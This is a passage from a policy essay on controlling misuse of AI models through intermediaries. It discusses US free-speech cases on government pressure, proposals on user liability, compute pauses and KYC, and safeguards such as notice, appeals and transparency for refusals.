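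Rules aimed at users are also enforced unevenly. The record industry pursued a tiny and largely random share of file-sharers, and those who could not afford to settle suffered most. But a defendant knows about the case and can point to others who weren't charged, while users who can't find a Xi model may not know that the Biden models remain.

### When officials lean on a company

A government can also use intermediaries to suppress things that it could not lawfully ban, though the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits this. The US Supreme Court case *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban anything, but it wrote to distributors thanking them in advance for their cooperation and reminding them that it could recommend prosecution,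 and a police officer usually visited soon afterwards.

One distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices. It stopped taking orders for the listed books and collected unsold copies from shops. The state admitted that several of the publications were not legally obscene. The court held that this system was more dangerous to free speech than criminal prosecution, because a prosecutor has to prove obscenity at a trial, while the commission offered no advance notice, hearing or review by a judge.

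The court also let the publishers sue, although the commission had written only to distributors. It reasoned that a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court, while a publisher may lose its whole investment in a book. By the same reasoning, a model host has little reason to go to court over one file out of millions.

The court repeated the principle in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association (NRA), an American gun-rights group (opinion reproduced in FindLaw, 2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, was investigating insurance that the NRA offered its members, some of which was illegal. The NRA alleged that she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent banks and insurers letters encouraging them to consider the "reputational risks"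 of dealing with such groups.

The justices unanimously held that officials may criticise a group and enforce insurance law against its partners, but may not use their power over those partners to punish the group's speech. Quoting legal scholars, they noted that pressure on intermediaries works because intermediaries are often less committed to the message than the speaker and less willing to anger a regulator. They treated an offer to ignore violations like a threat to prosecute them.

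The NRA established the principle but got no damages from Vullo. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, *NRA v. Vullo* (2025) gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) quotes the judges' reasoning that the link between lawful enforcement against a business partner and harm to the NRA's speech was too indirect. In February 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

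These rulings would help if an American official threatened Hugging Face to get a satirical model removed, but they would do much less for a start-up that can't rent chips. Justice Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that coercing an intermediary does not by itself violate the First Amendment, since governments coerce companies whenever they enforce a law. The start-up would have to show that the official had restricted or punished its speech, which would be hard if it was training a model to design drugs.

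The rulings also do not cover companies that act on their own. Nobody has shown that a government ordered Mastercard to do anything about Steam, so the First Amendment gives the affected game developers no claim. Officials can still speak to companies, and the Congressional Research Service notes that *Bantam Books* allows genuine consultation to help a company comply with the law. Outsiders often struggle to tell helpful advice from a threat, particularly when the conversation is private.

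### Should responsibility lie with users, or with defences?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, prefers to start by making users liable. In a January 2025 essay, he argued that it is often unclear how a developer's choices lead to a harmful use, whereas the user decides exactly how to use a system. He added that user liability would encourage tools that keep a person in charge. He also discussed liability for deployers and for the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over, which would give those owners a reason to secure their equipment.

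Liability leaves lawful users alone, but it works only if the wrongdoer can be found and cares about the penalty. Neither is likely for an anonymous teenager, and no payment could compensate for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Under his proposal, large AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running.

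Under Buterin's proposal, approval would apply to every chip it covers or to none, so no authority could single out a company it disliked, and no provider would have to investigate its customers. The proposal shows that a control on hardware doesn't have to identify anyone. But this control can't distinguish good uses from bad ones, so a pause would affect every lawful project at the same time and makes sense only as an emergency measure.

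The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most defences where the harm occurs. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) they use the example of a phishing email, which tricks someone into revealing a password. The email may look like ordinary marketing, so neither the model nor its developer can detect its purpose. An email provider can check the sender and the link, whether a person or a machine wrote the message. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that limiting who has powerful AI would concentrate power and leave society fragile if the limits failed.

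This argument is convincing for phishing, and probably for many cyberattacks, because defenders have to fix weak systems anyway. It is less convincing for fake nudes, because potential victims have no protection comparable to a spam filter. A school can punish the person who shares a picture, and a platform can delete it, but by then the victim has already suffered much of the harm.

Downstream defences also involve surveillance. A spam filter scans everyone's email and sometimes hides a message that the recipient wanted. People accept this partly because the filter serves the recipient, who can check the spam folder and recover the message. Few refusals by an AI intermediary are that easy to notice and reverse.

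### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways of controlling harmful use. It assumes each takes its usual form, though a careful law could improve any of them.

| | User prosecution | KYC above a compute threshold | KYC for all | Host takedown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is identified? | Suspects, and sometimes people who share their connection | A few hundred large customers, mostly companies | Every customer | Sometimes the uploader, rarely the downloaders |
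| Who is watched? | Suspects, often under a warrant | The same large customers | Potentially every customer | Uploaders, and users if the host runs the model |
| Who is wrongly refused? | Nobody, but some innocent people face charges | New firms and firms with complicated ownership | People without accepted documents, and false matches | Anyone with a lawful use for the file |
| Who is punished? | Convicted users | Providers that skip checks and customers that lie | The same, but including small customers | Hosts that ignore the law, and sometimes banned uploaders |
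| What appeal exists? | A trial and higher courts, at a high cost | Depends on the contract and the regulator | Often only customer service | A complaint by the uploader in the EU, usually nothing for downloaders |

KYC above a high threshold is the least coercive of the four measures for individuals, mainly because it hardly involves them. Its errors affect companies that usually have lawyers. But KYC can do little about harms that need only a few chips, so comparing it with a prosecution for fake nudes, which addresses a different problem, is slightly unfair.

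KYC for all is much harder to justify, because it collects information about everybody and a serious offender can use a stolen account. From 2007 to 2012, South Korea required large websites to verify people's identities before they could post. A study for the telecoms regulator found that the share of malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0%. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular sites, and the next year the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the requirement. Identity checks may deter someone who wants to rent chips for a crime more than someone who wants to insult a stranger. Still, South Korea's experience suggests that a universal check can do little good while creating a valuable target for thieves.

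Host takedown and user prosecution are harder to rank. Takedown is milder than prosecution, but it involves no hearing and also affects lawful users. It seems clearly preferable for a file that combines a named woman's likeness with pornography. For a general language model that answers every question, prosecuting the people who misuse it would probably interfere less with everyone else.

### Safeguards that reduce coercion

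A high threshold for checks does the most to protect individuals. Suppose a check takes ten minutes for each of a million ordinary customers, or 40 hours for each of 300 very large ones. The ordinary customers would spend about 167,000 hours in total, and the large ones 12,000. The law should specify who may lower the threshold and on what evidence, since worries about training runs being split to stay below it will create pressure to lower it.

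Providers should also keep as few records as they can, because governments and companies tend to find new uses for existing information. Kreimer cites a report that the FBI was issuing more than 30,000 secret demands a year for transaction records held by private companies, and notes that eBay volunteered its data to the police. A provider could check a passport, record that it had done so and delete the image, while keeping the bills that investigators are most likely to need. Providers would have to keep more evidence of some checks, since an auditor can't assess a decision about a company's ownership without seeing the documents.

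People can't challenge a refusal they don't know about, so the provider should tell the customer which rule it applied and what evidence would change the decision. In Britain, for contracts made since April 2026, banks generally have to give 90 days' notice and a written reason before closing an account, with exceptions for cases such as suspected serious crime. A compute provider could need similar exceptions, but a judge or regulator should approve any long period of secrecy.

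An appeal should go to someone who doesn't work for the provider and can restore service quickly. *Bantam Books* suggests that the right to appeal should belong to the people who lose most from a refusal, including a researcher who needed a deleted model, as well as to the intermediary. Appeals can also create privacy risks. In 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of which they had submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

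Appeals alone may not change a company's incentives, because many refused users will give up. Tushnet (2012) argues that if the law protects intermediaries from liability for users' unlawful speech, lawmakers should also consider ways to deter intermediaries from interfering with lawful speech. One way is to charge a host for wrongful removals. In Hamdani's example of the photographs, a charge of 200 for each lawful photograph removed would raise the cost of the less accurate screening technology from 60,000 to 78,000. The company would then choose the more accurate one, which costs 70,000. But a private host has its own right to decide what to publish, at least in the United States, so a government could more easily impose such a charge on a compute provider than on a site with editorial policies.

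Finally, intermediaries should publish what they refuse and why. GitHub posts many of the removal requests it receives, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires larger platforms to send their reasons for removals to a public database. If model hosts had kept a similar public record, anyone could have noticed that Hugging Face had removed singing models of Xi but not of Biden, and asked whether a government was involved. Entries should leave out customers' names and the details of models that depict private people, because a list of deleted files can help people find copies.
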